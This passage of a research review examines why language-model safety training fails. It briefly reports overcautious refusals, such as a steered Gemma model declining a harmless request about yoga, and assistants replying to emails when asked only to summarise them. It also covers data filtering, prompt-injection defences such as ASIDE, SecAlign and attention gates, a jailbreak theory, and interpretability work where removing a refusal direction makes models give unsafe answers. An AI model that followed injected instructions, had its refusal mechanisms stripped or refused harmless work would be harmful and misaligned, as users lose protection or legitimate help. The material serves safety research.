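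The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's processing of dangerous material. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't raise the filtered models' scores. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, however, the filtered models used it well, while models with circuit breaking mostly did not. Tests like these can help to distinguish refusal from ignorance:

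| Test | Model that won't help | Model that can't |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless factual questions on the subject | Answers correctly | Scores near chance |
| Harmful requests after fine-tuning on unrelated harmless text | May start giving useful answers | Gives poor answers, even if it complies |
| Harmful requests with the necessary facts in the prompt | Usually still refuses | May give useful answers |

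Whether a model "can't" help depends on how much effort an attacker is willing to make. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant biology. In Glarou and Jaggi's *DETER* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model trained on data filtered to remove medical documents needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. Training the model against medical text during pretraining raised the requirement to 2.09 million tokens. These figures aren't directly comparable with the biology results, because predicting medical papers depends partly on their style, which a model can pick up quickly, while the specialist questions used in the biology tests measure factual knowledge.

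Filtering may also change how well a model learns to refuse. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens rather than whole documents. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, this was equivalent to cutting the compute used to learn medicine by a factor of 7,000, compared with about 30 for filtering documents. The token-filtered models also learned to refuse medical requests better than an unfiltered model did. This was surprising because earlier studies had found that removing toxic text made correct refusals harder to teach. The difference might come from the subject or the method of filtering, so researchers who filter a corpus need to measure the effect on refusal separately.

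Filtering is also less promising for failures that don't depend on specialist knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. For example, a filter could hardly remove all the fiction that might make a model susceptible to role play.

The largest published example of data removal comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, which released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. As Baptista reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning tasks. The released model solved 81.0% of tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the cuts solved 90.5%. The comparison can't separate the effects of the two cuts.

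It also probably doesn't measure the effect of pretraining data. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so the cuts seem to apply to what came after K3's pretraining. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved only 33.3% of the tasks. The extra training therefore raised the score by 47.7 points even without the cyberattack material, perhaps because general coding skill is enough for many of the tasks.

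The drop from 90.5% to 81.0% also doesn't show that the model became more likely to refuse. TechInformed reported that British and American government testers had found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive tasks. But K3 didn't exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine to run its own code in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average, so K3 was willing to help but often unable to. To find out whether Moonshot's cuts changed willingness as well as ability, testers would have to give both versions of K3.1 Pro harmful requests that either could carry out, and count the refusals.

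## Testing whether the architecture is the cause

To test a different architecture, researchers usually have to pretrain a new model from scratch. They also have to decide what they mean by "architectural flaw", because people use the phrase to mean three different things.

| What "architectural flaw" can mean | Example of a claim | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| A property of all transformers | Any text in the prompt can influence the decision to refuse | Train a transformer and a model without that property on the same data |
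| A difference between designs | Mixture-of-experts models refuse more reliably than dense ones | Train both designs on the same data |
| No built-in boundary between instructions and data | An assistant obeys a command in a web page because the page reaches it in the same form as the user's request | Add a boundary and keep the training the same |

Nearly all current chat models are transformers, in which each position in the text draws information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. A dense transformer uses every weight to process every token, while in a mixture-of-experts model a router sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks. State-space models replace attention with a running summary of fixed size. Diffusion models refine a whole passage in several steps, whereas ordinary autoregressive models write it one token at a time.

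### Comparing released designs

The three safest of the 32 models in Huawei's study were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B and the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. All three are mixture-of-experts models, but they also all reason before answering, and two come from the same developer, so we can't conclude from this that the architecture made them safer.

Other results in the study count against a simple rule that mixture-of-experts models are safer. Li and colleagues found that the dense models Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Ministral 3 14B were safer than the instruction-following version of Qwen3-Next. The reasoning version, built on the same base model, ranked above all three, so changing the post-training was enough to reverse the order. The study had no dense version of Qwen3-Next for comparison, so the mixture-of-experts design might still improve safety.

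To test this fairly, researchers would pretrain dense and mixture-of-experts models on the same text with the same tokeniser, give them the same post-training and attack them in the same way. They would need several pretraining runs of each design to allow for chance differences between runs. They would also have to decide what counts as the same size. Qwen3-Next has 80 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. A dense model with 3 billion parameters would match its computation per token, and one with 80 billion would match its total parameter count. If the mixture-of-experts model were safer than both, size would be unlikely to explain the difference.

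The same experiment could compare transformers with state-space or diffusion models, and it would be more informative if it included both attacks that the architecture should affect and attacks that it may not. If generating text from left to right makes models vulnerable to attackers who supply the opening words of a reply, a diffusion model trained on the same data should resist that attack better. It wouldn't necessarily do better on requests in less-used languages.

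### Failures that every model shares

When an attack works on every model, the cause could be the architecture the models share or their similar training. In Huawei's study, for example, attacks that supplied the opening words of a reply worked on models of many sizes and designs. But Li and colleagues point out that developers typically train models to predict only the assistant's words, not to judge them. If either the architecture or the training alone would make every model fail, testing another model that shares both wouldn't help to identify the cause.

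Qi and colleagues greatly reduced this weakness in Llama 2 7B Chat by fine-tuning alone, which is evidence that training matters. A different architecture might also have prevented the failure, but a survey of existing transformers can't show that.

### The argument that prompt injection is inherent

The most common architectural claim concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made this claim in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on the centre's website in December 2025. His example is a recruitment system that scores CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate.

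In SQL injection, an older attack on databases, an attacker types a command into a field meant for data. Programmers can prevent this by sending the data separately, so that the database never interprets it as a command. David C argues that language models have nothing equivalent, because they only predict the next token from all the text so far. Training a model to favour instructions over data, or marking the data for it, adds a distinction that the technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and advises developers to limit what a model can do if an injection succeeds. For instance, a model that reads emails from strangers shouldn't have access to privileged tools.

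This argument gives a good reason to doubt that training can stop every injection, but not to expect that many will still succeed after training.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned a similar argument into a theorem. A standard model gives each token the same embedding (the vector that represents it at the network's input) whether it comes from a trusted instruction or a stranger's email. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart from their representations is

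½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of representation have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, for example, even a perfect classifier would be wrong 5% of the time. The proof adds that untrusted text reaches the model's decisions through attention, and that finite training can't cover every way of encoding a request. Training alone therefore can't guarantee that the encoding will never change a decision.

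The theorem is weaker than it may sound. Identical embeddings prove only that the two kinds of text overlap at the network's input. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap continues in later layers, where context could separate them. They measured representations inside Llama 3.1 8B, but their measure shows how much two distributions differ, not whether they overlap. The point about finite training applies to almost anything a network learns. In their own experiment, two models refused the harmful requests in all five injection attacks.

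Measurements inside models support the idea that the boundary is weak. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the source of a text more by its style than by its tags, and that attack success rose from 2% to 70% between the least and most confusing injections. Training could explain this just as well as architecture does. Tags and style nearly always agree in ordinary training conversations, so a model has little reason to learn which one to rely on.

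### Adding a boundary without changing the training

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tested the architectural explanation by adding a boundary between instructions and data. The method rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, turning each pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, x₁). The same word therefore has different vectors in an instruction and in an email. The software that assembles the prompt decides which text is data, and an attacker can't change that by writing different words.

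The ASIDE study fine-tuned six base models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. Each model had a standard version, an ASIDE version and a version using ISE, an earlier method that adds a learned vector to the embeddings of data tokens. The standard version was a fair baseline because it had special markers around the data and a prompt explaining which part was instructions and which was data. The researchers chose each version's training settings by its error on held-out examples, not by its attack success rate.

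The table shows attack success rates averaged over the six models.

| Test | Standard | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in text (BIPIA) | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| Instructions hidden in code (BIPIA) | 15.4% | 14.6% | 8.7% |
| Instructions after the data (StruQ) | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| Instructions before and after the data (StruQ) | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |
| Direct attacks by the user (TensorTrust) | 45.2% | 46.9% | 36.6% |
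| Direct attacks by the user (RuLES) | 72.1% | 75.3% | 72.1% |

The results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. In the fourth row, ASIDE cut the rate from 45.3% to 7.6% on Qwen3 8B and from 24.3% to 10.8% on Mistral 7B, but the average for the other four models barely changed (50.2% against 49.4%). ASIDE wasn't always the better of the two new designs. *Semantic Overlays* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, notes that ISE did better against direct attacks on Qwen3.

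Still, this is much stronger evidence about architecture than any comparison of released models. The versions of each model shared a base model, training data and training method, so the way they represented data probably caused most of the difference. In another experiment that supports this, Zverev and colleagues took a trained ASIDE model and gave the injected words the embeddings used for instructions. The model then obeyed almost twice as many of the injected instructions.

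The weak results for ISE suggest that labelling the data isn't enough. A simple classifier could separate instructions from data perfectly at the input of both ISE and ASIDE models, but in later layers its accuracy on ISE fell to about what it was on the standard model. ASIDE also only makes the label available, and the model still has to learn to act on it. Pant and colleagues list ASIDE among the designs their theorem doesn't cover, but ASIDE models still followed many injected instructions.

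With ordinary fine-tuning, the failure in several of these models therefore lies at least partly in the missing boundary. The experiment covers only single exchanges. It doesn't show what would happen if developers used the rotation throughout pretraining, or whether standard models could catch up if their training included injections.

### The reply from training-based defences

SecAlign is a training-based defence that uses preference optimisation on pairs of responses, where the better response follows the user and the worse one follows an injected instruction. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares it with an architectural defence trained on the same pairs. The architectural defence changes the attention heads, the parts of each layer that decide how much one token draws on another. It multiplies each head's attention to trusted and untrusted text by separate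 learned numbers between 0 and 1, called gates, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If a head splits its attention equally between a user's request and an injected command, gates of 1 and 0.1 change the split to about 91% and 9%.

| Model | Attack | No defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Fixed injections (AgentDojo) | 23.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Injections by a trained attacker | 99% | 82% | 1% |
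| GPT-OSS-20B | Injections by a trained attacker | 97% | 85% | 10% |

The first row, for fixed injections, is good evidence for training-based defences. SecAlign prevented about nine in ten of the attacks that succeeded without it, with no change to the architecture, and the model also completed more of its tasks. In the other rows, a second language model, trained by reinforcement learning to write successful injections, defeated SecAlign most of the time. The low attack success rate on fixed injections was therefore a poor guide to SecAlign's resistance, and a developer who looked only at that test could reasonably conclude that a boundary is unnecessary.

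The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the boundary, though. Both methods used the same training pairs, but SecAlign adjusted 349 million parameters in Llama and the attention gates only 46,080. SecAlign's broader changes had side effects. With one worked example in the prompt, it scored 2.0% on school mathematics, compared with 93.7% for the original model, often because it answered the example instead of the question. Its weakness under attack might likewise come from learning shortcuts. Shilov and colleagues could test this by giving SecAlign a similarly small number of parameters to adjust, or by training the larger set in a model that also has the gates. They also acknowledge that more varied training data might fix some of SecAlign's problems.

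The 10% in the last row may also be too low. An attacker trained against the gated GPT-OSS model succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, so it had few successes to learn from. The most effective attacks on that model came from an attacker trained against SecAlign. A stronger method with access to the weights still reached a 50% success rate against the gates, but needed about three times as much computing as against SecAlign. So the boundary increased the computing needed for an attack but didn't make attacks impossible, which is roughly what we would expect from David C's argument for any defence inside the model.

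Boundaries can also make a model less useful. When Shilov and colleagues adapted ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, the model could hardly call tools and completed at most 10% of the tasks in any of their agent tests. In one test, the gates cut Llama's completed tasks from 33.7% to 18.3%. Some attacks may then fail simply because the model can no longer act.

### Attacks without an injected instruction

A perfect boundary would not stop every attack. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. If the statement is false and the assistant believes it, the attack succeeds. But if the assistant ignores all such statements, it will also ignore real approvals. A human clerk who couldn't check the approval would have the same problem, so changing the network's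 architecture wouldn't solve it.

They tested Llama 3.3 70B on pairs of emails that differed in one clause. One version falsely claimed that the assistant was authorized to reply, and the other made a neutral request. When the user had asked only for a summary, the assistant should not have replied to either version, but it replied to 54.0% of the emails claiming authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. SecAlign, which was trained against injections, replied to 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim made little difference, so this test mostly shows that both models did more than the user asked, and that the model trained against injections did so more often. Better evidence for their argument comes from an automated attacker that invented misleading contexts. It succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant, while fixed attacks on the same assistant had succeeded less than 1% of the time.

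### Refusal-escape directions

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, propose a more general theory, in which jailbreaks exploit weaknesses in the structure of the transformer itself. They treat a prompt as a list of vectors that an attacker can change by tiny amounts. Let g be the change that most increases the model's tendency to answer a harmful request. Some of g may work by making the request look less harmful to the model, and P(g) is that part. The rest is the refusal-escape direction:

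R = g − P(g)

Suppose g is (3, 4) and only the first number affects how harmful the request looks. Then R is (0, 4), so an attacker can push the model towards answering without changing how harmful the request looks. If R were zero, no tiny change could do this.

The theory assumes that near a harmful prompt, only certain directions affect how the model interprets the harm. It also treats prompts as continuous, while real attackers must choose whole tokens.

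Chen and colleagues prove from these assumptions that R is exactly the sum of contributions from the network's operations. These include attention, the feed-forward layers, normalisation (which rescales the numbers between steps) and the residual connections that carry information past each layer. A final "terminal" contribution comes from any mismatch at the end of the network between what controls refusal and what represents harm. The proof uses the chain rule and works for any weights. It therefore doesn't show that a network without normalisation would be safer, because training that network would produce different weights.

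Their main theorem, about a trade-off between safety and usefulness, assumes the functions involved are analytic, which means their values in one small region determine their values everywhere in a connected area. A polynomial that equals x² between 0 and 1, for example, can't equal x³ between 2 and 3. So if removing R near harmful prompts requires the attention and feed-forward layers to follow one function, and good answers to harmless prompts require another, no choice of weights can do both exactly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved the two functions differ in every real model, and that reducing R without eliminating it may be enough in practice. In a mixture-of-experts model, the assumption holds only within regions where the router makes the same choices, so the theorem doesn't rule out a model that sends harmful and harmless prompts through different experts.

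The measurements used 100 successful jailbreaks for each combination of five models and five attack methods. Because the study had no independent measure of which directions affect the model's reading of harm, it used the direction that most affected refusal on the original prompt, which makes R zero there by definition. Adding blank positions to match the length of the jailbreak made R nonzero. This is close to inevitable, because the reference direction is zero in the new positions and the model will almost always respond at least slightly to changes there.

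They also found that R accounts for nearly all of the shift towards answering from the original prompt to the jailbreak. That too follows from the definition for attacks that leave the request intact and add text around it, since all the change is in the added positions. The finding that the terminal contribution was the most consistent doesn't follow as directly, but it still depends on the choice of reference direction.

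Chen and colleagues did not compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones or with harmless rewordings, and they list both comparisons as future work. They also did not test whether suppressing R makes jailbreaks fail. Even if it did, the cause could still be training, since all five models are transformers that their developers had trained to refuse. To support a claim about architecture, researchers would have to change the operations that, according to the theory, cause the failure, train the new network on the same data, and repeat the attacks.

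## What studies of refusal inside the model can locate

When a model's weights are public, researchers can record the numbers it computes while it processes a jailbreak, change some of them, and see whether it still answers. Such experiments have found parts of the network that carry out refusals. Using these findings to draw conclusions about the training that made those refusals fragile requires a further inference.

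### The refusal direction

Each layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (2,048 numbers in OLMo 2 1B). Researchers often treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of change across the numbers, and many concepts seem to correspond roughly to directions.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted:

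r = mean activation on harmful instructions − mean activation on harmless instructions

They calculated r at every layer and at each template token between the instruction and the answer, then kept the version that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions. If each token had only two numbers, subtracting an average of (1, 2) from an average of (5, 2) would give r = (4, 0).

Finding r establishes only a correlation. The harmful instructions might be longer than the harmless ones, or end differently, and r would reflect those differences too. Arditi and colleagues therefore removed the direction from the activations while the model processed harmful requests, which in the small example turns (5, 2) into (0, 2). They also added r while the model processed harmless requests, which turns (1, 2) into (5, 2). If the direction merely accompanied refusal, neither change should affect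 the model's behaviour.

Both changes worked in all 13 chat models tested, which came from five families and had 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction made them refuse far fewer and give unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests, and Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removal barely changed most scores on general knowledge and mathematics, so it had not simply broken the models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) repeated both tests on newer models and also compared answer formats on questions about dangerous subjects. Removing the direction made open-ended refusals less likely but left the multiple-choice answers essentially unchanged, so it affected the models' willingness to answer much more than their knowledge.

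In some models, though, refusal didn't depend on the direction alone. With the direction removed, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of HarmBench requests without a system prompt, but only 4.4% with Meta's default prompt. For Qwen 72B, the figures were 79.2% without a system prompt and 78.0% with one. Llama 2's prompt contains safety instructions, but Arditi and colleagues found that its wording alone didn't seem to explain the difference between the model families.

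Arditi and colleagues also examined how one attack affects the refusal direction. They took 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B refused and ran each one unchanged, with a string that jailbreaks the model, and with a random string of the same length. The direction stayed strongly active with the random string, but the jailbreak string reduced its activation to about the level of harmless requests. With the jailbreak string, the attention heads that contributed most to the direction shifted from the request to the string. This suggests how such strings work, but they acknowledge that the analysis covers only one model and one string. They also don't know what the direction represents. They named it for its effect, and it might represent harm or danger rather than refusal.

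### More than one direction

In 2025, Tom Wollschläger and others described refusal as a cone of a few dimensions, according to Chang and colleagues (the team that compared repeated pretraining runs). Any direction within such a cone can influence refusal, so the single direction found by subtracting averages may be only one of several.

This is consistent with the removal results, because several signals can contribute to a refusal even if only one is indispensable. Suppose a model refuses when three signals add up to at least 4, and a harmful request produces signals of 3, 1 and 1. Removing the largest leaves a total of 2, so the model answers, but removing either of the others leaves 4, so it still refuses.

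Real models seem to behave somewhat like this. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) found that removing one direction was enough to raise attack success rates sharply in four models, and concluded that any extra directions gave the models no effective backup. Coalson and Hong then trained models to refuse with the directions already found suppressed, which forced each model to develop new ones. The average attack success rate across six kinds of jailbreak fell to 1.6%. The training also included 5,000 harmful prompts with refusals, so some of the improvement may have come from additional safety training in general. But the result suggests that developers can change a model's reliance on one direction in post-training.

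### Recognising harm and refusing

A model could answer a jailbreak because it doesn't represent the request as harmful, or because it does and answers anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Jiachen Zhao and others, 2025) reports that models represent harmfulness mainly at the end of the instruction and refusal at the tokens after it. It also reports that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal without changing how the model represented the request's harmfulness.

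In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) found a similar pattern in role-play attacks. They wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, with the same topic and form, and presented each request plainly and inside four role-play scenarios. Across four models and two sets of requests, the models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the harmful requests when they were presented plainly, and 0% to 10.4% with role play, averaged over the scenarios.

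To see what had changed inside the models, the team measured how much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests survived the role play:

score = (d · r) / (r · r)

Here r is the average difference in activations between plain harmful and harmless requests, d is the same difference when the requests use role play, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A score of 1 means the original difference remains at full strength, and 0 means none of it remains.

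| Where the team measured (late layers, three models) | Score when role play overcame a refusal | Score when the model still refused |
|---|---|---|
| At the tokens just before the answer | 0.09 to 0.14 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| At the request itself | 0.75 to 0.80 | Not summarised as a range |

The models therefore still distinguished harmful from harmless requests while processing them, but much less of the distinction remained just before the answer began. Role-play instructions might dilute any signal at that point, but the last column shows that the signal was about twice as strong when the model went on to refuse.

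These scores are correlations, so the team also edited the activations just before the answer. Shifting them back towards their values without role play restored refusal, in some settings on every request, but the team chose and tested the edit on the same requests. A later experiment used separate requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, the team replaced the outputs of three attention heads with those from a prompt without the fictional scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 percentage points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6), and replacing matched random heads had no comparable effect.

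However, the edits weren't specific to harm. Shifting activations to cancel the scenario also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The serving layer also differed, because in every model but Gemma the plain prompts had a short system message and the role-play prompts didn't. Gemma still showed the same pattern, so the missing message probably doesn't explain the pattern, but it may have affected the other models' exact scores.

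Chang and colleagues give a good reason to be cautious about any supposed harm signal. They calculated a harm direction at the last token of the instruction for 75 small models, each from a separate pretraining run. In 71 of them, the identity of that token explained 97% to 99% of the variation along the direction. In the examples they had used, 84% of harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of harmless ones. The direction apparently reflected how instructions end, so it would have seemed to detect harm very well on any test set with the same pattern. Chowdhury and colleagues reduced this risk by matching the form of their requests. But researchers who claim a model "knew" a request was harmful should test the signal on requests whose wording and punctuation don't reveal whether they are harmful.

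Refusal may also depend on different things in different model families. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of the activations between matched requests that the model judged differently. In OLMo 3 7B, swapping 16 directions related to morality reproduced 66% of the full swap's effect on the model's moral judgement but only 24% of its effect on refusal. Refusal in that model seemed to depend mainly on a narrower signal of harm. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar test reproduced 79% of the effect on judgement and 85% of the effect on refusal. The OLMo result comes from 42 pairs of requests, and the interval for a direct estimate of the gap between judgement and refusal included zero. Still, a mechanism found in one family may not explain the same attack's success on another.

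### Are jailbreaks one failure?

Coalson and Hong tested six kinds of jailbreak, ranging from optimised strings to role play and persuasion, and found that all six usually reduced the activity of the refusal direction, by up to 83%. This supports the view that every jailbreak suppresses the same refusal direction, in which case developers might treat them as one problem with one repair.

Other evidence suggests that attacks don't all work the same way inside the model. It comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict something from a model's activations. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch et al., 2025) found that probes trained to predict the success of one type of attack often failed on other types. If all attacks worked the same way, the probes should have transferred better. Their failure isn't conclusive, because a probe can rely on the style of the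 attacks in its training data, much as the harm direction relied on the ends of instructions.

The two findings are compatible if different attacks make the refusal direction less active in different ways. A cipher might stop the model from detecting the harm at all, while role play might leave detection intact but weaken its influence on the answer. Strengthening the refusal direction might help against both attacks, but teaching the model to recognise more kinds of harmful request would probably help only against the cipher.

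Different parts of one jailbreak can work through different components of the model. In Llama, the fictional scenario in Chowdhury and colleagues' prompts acted largely through the three attention heads. The closing instructions acted more through a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. Replacing that layer's output cut harmful answers by 33.3 points.

A study that explains "jailbreaks" in general should therefore report internal measurements separately for each attack type. Measuring both the harm signal and the refusal signal would also give some evidence about which of the two explanations proposed in *Jailbroken* applies. An attack that weakens the refusal signal but leaves the harm signal strong fits competing objectives better, while an attack that weakens both fits mismatched generalisation better.

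### When training builds refusal

Fully open models come with checkpoints from several training stages, so researchers can look for when a refusal direction appears. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, compared five checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B on 60 harmful prompts. The base model refused few of them, and removing its direction changed almost nothing. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model refused nearly all of them, and removing the direction lowered its refusal rate. Removal had a larger effect after preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, although the direction stayed much the same.

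Reblitz-Richardson compared the final refusal direction in OLMo 3 7B with the corresponding direction in the base model. The cosine of the angle between them was 0.155, on a scale where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. The resemblance is weak but greater than chance would produce, since 95% of comparable unrelated directions scored below 0.070. The base model's direction had settled by the end of pretraining without moving any closer to the final one. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that post-training had largely built the refusal mechanism from scratch.

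That is a reasonable reading, but neither study rules out an earlier origin. Labunets's result for the base model was almost guaranteed, because a removal test can detect little in a model that hardly refuses. Cosines can also mislead, because training can move a representation without replacing it. In the same OLMo 3 model, SFT turned the directions related to morality by about 40 degrees, which Reblitz-Richardson interprets as reorienting something the model already had. A stronger test would add the base model's own direction to its activations and check whether the model starts to refuse. Chang and colleagues consider the question unsettled.

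Labunets also warns that comparing released checkpoints doesn't isolate the effect of a training stage, because the checkpoints differ in their data, training objective and optimisation history. If the refusal direction becomes more important after preference optimisation, the cause could be the method, the new examples or more training, and separating these requires controlled retraining.

Knowing when a mechanism appears also does little to explain what made it fragile. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, two copies of a model refused equally often after SFT, but the one trained on safety text late in pretraining kept more of its refusals through preference optimisation. A refusal direction that first appears during SFT could still get some of its robustness from the pretraining corpus.

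### How training choices change the mechanism

Controlled retraining gives better evidence about what shapes refusal inside a model. Nguyen and colleagues trained three base models with SFT, SFT with reasoning, and ORPO, and also compared the resulting refusal directions. In all three base models, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from SFT with reasoning.

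The team used patching to find the components that mattered most. Patching replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another and measures the effect on refusal. In Llama, the dominant effect came from an attention head after SFT and from a feed-forward layer after SFT with reasoning, while several feed-forward layers shared the effect after ORPO. In Qwen, feed-forward layers dominated after all three training methods. Both the training method and the base model therefore influenced which components mattered.

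These maps are uncertain, partly because the ORPO models also had different training data and each method had only one seed. When the team ran the same Gemma ORPO model twice with matching settings, 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%) changed from refused to answered. For some models, the ranking of the most important components also changed when the team resampled the prompts. The rankings had correlations of only 0.45 for Gemma after SFT and 0.39 after ORPO, compared with 0.93 after SFT with reasoning. A component that looks crucial in one trained Gemma model might not look crucial in another trained the same way.

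The study also shows that the most important component isn't always the best one to change. The team added the refusal direction to a Gemma model trained with reasoning, at two sets of layers. Adding it at the layers with the largest patching effects lowered the attack success rate by 5.8 points. Adding it at earlier layers, where harmful and harmless prompts differed most, lowered the rate by 18.8 points. Similarly, in the earlier work on editing facts, tracing a fact to a layer gave little guidance on where to edit it.

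Labunets tested a more specific training cause, the wording of refusals. Many safety datasets contain refusals that begin with the same few words, so each example pushes the model's activations in much the same way. One measure of how widely such changes spread is the stable rank, which is 1 if all the changes lie along a single direction and higher if they are spread over several. For the first words that the model learns to produce,

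stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common first word)

The stable rank is 1 if every refusal begins with "I" and 8 if eight openings are equally common. Labunets predicted that more varied openings would spread the resulting changes inside the model over more directions.

Labunets fine-tuned copies of OLMo 2 1B Instruct to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions, varying the number of different first words in the refusals from one to 16 across copies. Labunets then compared the copies at the point when each first refused at least 60% of the time. With more varied openings, the stable rank of the internal changes rose, and removing one direction prevented fewer refusals. This is good evidence that a detail of the training examples can affect how concentrated refusal is. But the experiment used one small model that already had safety training and only tested removing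 the direction, so nobody yet knows whether varied openings also make a model harder to jailbreak with prompts.

### One recipe, several internal versions

Chang and colleagues repeated pretraining with the same recipe and showed how much these internal details can still vary. They calculated refusal directions for 12 one-billion-parameter models from three runs. The average cosine between directions was 0.947 for models from the same run with different post-training seeds, but −0.021, almost a right angle, for models from different runs.

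The runs produced these different directions even though they used the same data, architecture and post-training method. Each run had apparently arranged similar information in its own way, as two maps of a city might have north pointing in different directions. Finding such different directions in two companies' models would therefore not by itself show that the companies had trained refusal differently.

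The team tested this by fitting a rotation between each pair of models, using their activations on the same set of other instructions. Removing a model's own refusal direction raised its average rate of answering plain harmful requests from 26% to 94%. Removing another run's direction without rotating it had almost no effect. Removing it after rotation produced about 90% of that increase on average. A rotation fitted on mismatched prompts produced only about 4%, so the fitting procedure alone doesn't explain the result.

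The runs also responded differently to individual jailbreaks, and the activity of the refusal direction accounts for part of that. For each prompt, the team measured how active the direction was in one model. They then set the activity in a model from another run to the same relative level and attacked the edited model. The share of the difference that this closed was

closure = (r_edited − r_before) / (r_same run − r_before)

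where each r is a correlation between two models' rates of answering the jailbreaks. In the first three pairs, the correlation between runs rose from about 0.82 to 0.90, compared with about 0.98 for models from the same run. That gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (0.98 − 0.82) = 0.5. Over 12 pairs, the average closure was 0.492 (95% interval 0.469 to 0.515).

Changing a single number for each prompt moved one run's pattern of vulnerability about halfway towards another's. When the team assigned the values to the wrong prompts, the models became less alike. When it made the edit at a different layer and token, the closure was only 0.029. These results are unusually precise evidence about which part of a network carries a difference in behaviour. But the difference came from chance variation between training runs, which nobody could have learned by examining the refusal direction in one finished model.

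### A place in the network is not a stage of training

Every stage of training changes the same weights, so even a true, well-tested finding that a failure occurs in the refusal direction does not show that post-training caused it. Researchers often make that inference anyway.

Suppose a study shows that role play weakens a model's refusal signal just before the answer. Limited refusal examples, fiction in the training corpus or preference optimisation could each produce that result, so measuring the signal again would do little to identify the cause.

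To connect a failure's location in the model with the training stage that caused it, researchers need to change the training and measure the mechanism in the same experiment. They could post-train several copies of one base model with role-play refusals and several without, then attack them all. They could then give the second group the first group's refusal signal on each prompt, as Chang and colleagues did between pretraining runs. Suppose the copies trained without role-play refusals answer 40% of jailbreaks and the others answer 15%. If the edit lowers the 40% to 25%, it accounts for 15 points of the 25-point gap. The researchers would know that the missing examples caused the gap in this recipe and that about 60% of the effect could pass through the refusal signal. The rest would have to work in some other way.

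Internal measurements are also useful without retraining, mostly for ruling out explanations. If a model's harm signal remains strong during an attack, and the signal passes tests on carefully matched requests, then failure to recognise harm is a poor explanation for that attack. Even without knowing how the weakness arose, a developer could then put less effort into teaching the model to identify such requests and more into changing how it responds to them.

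### When several internal explanations fit

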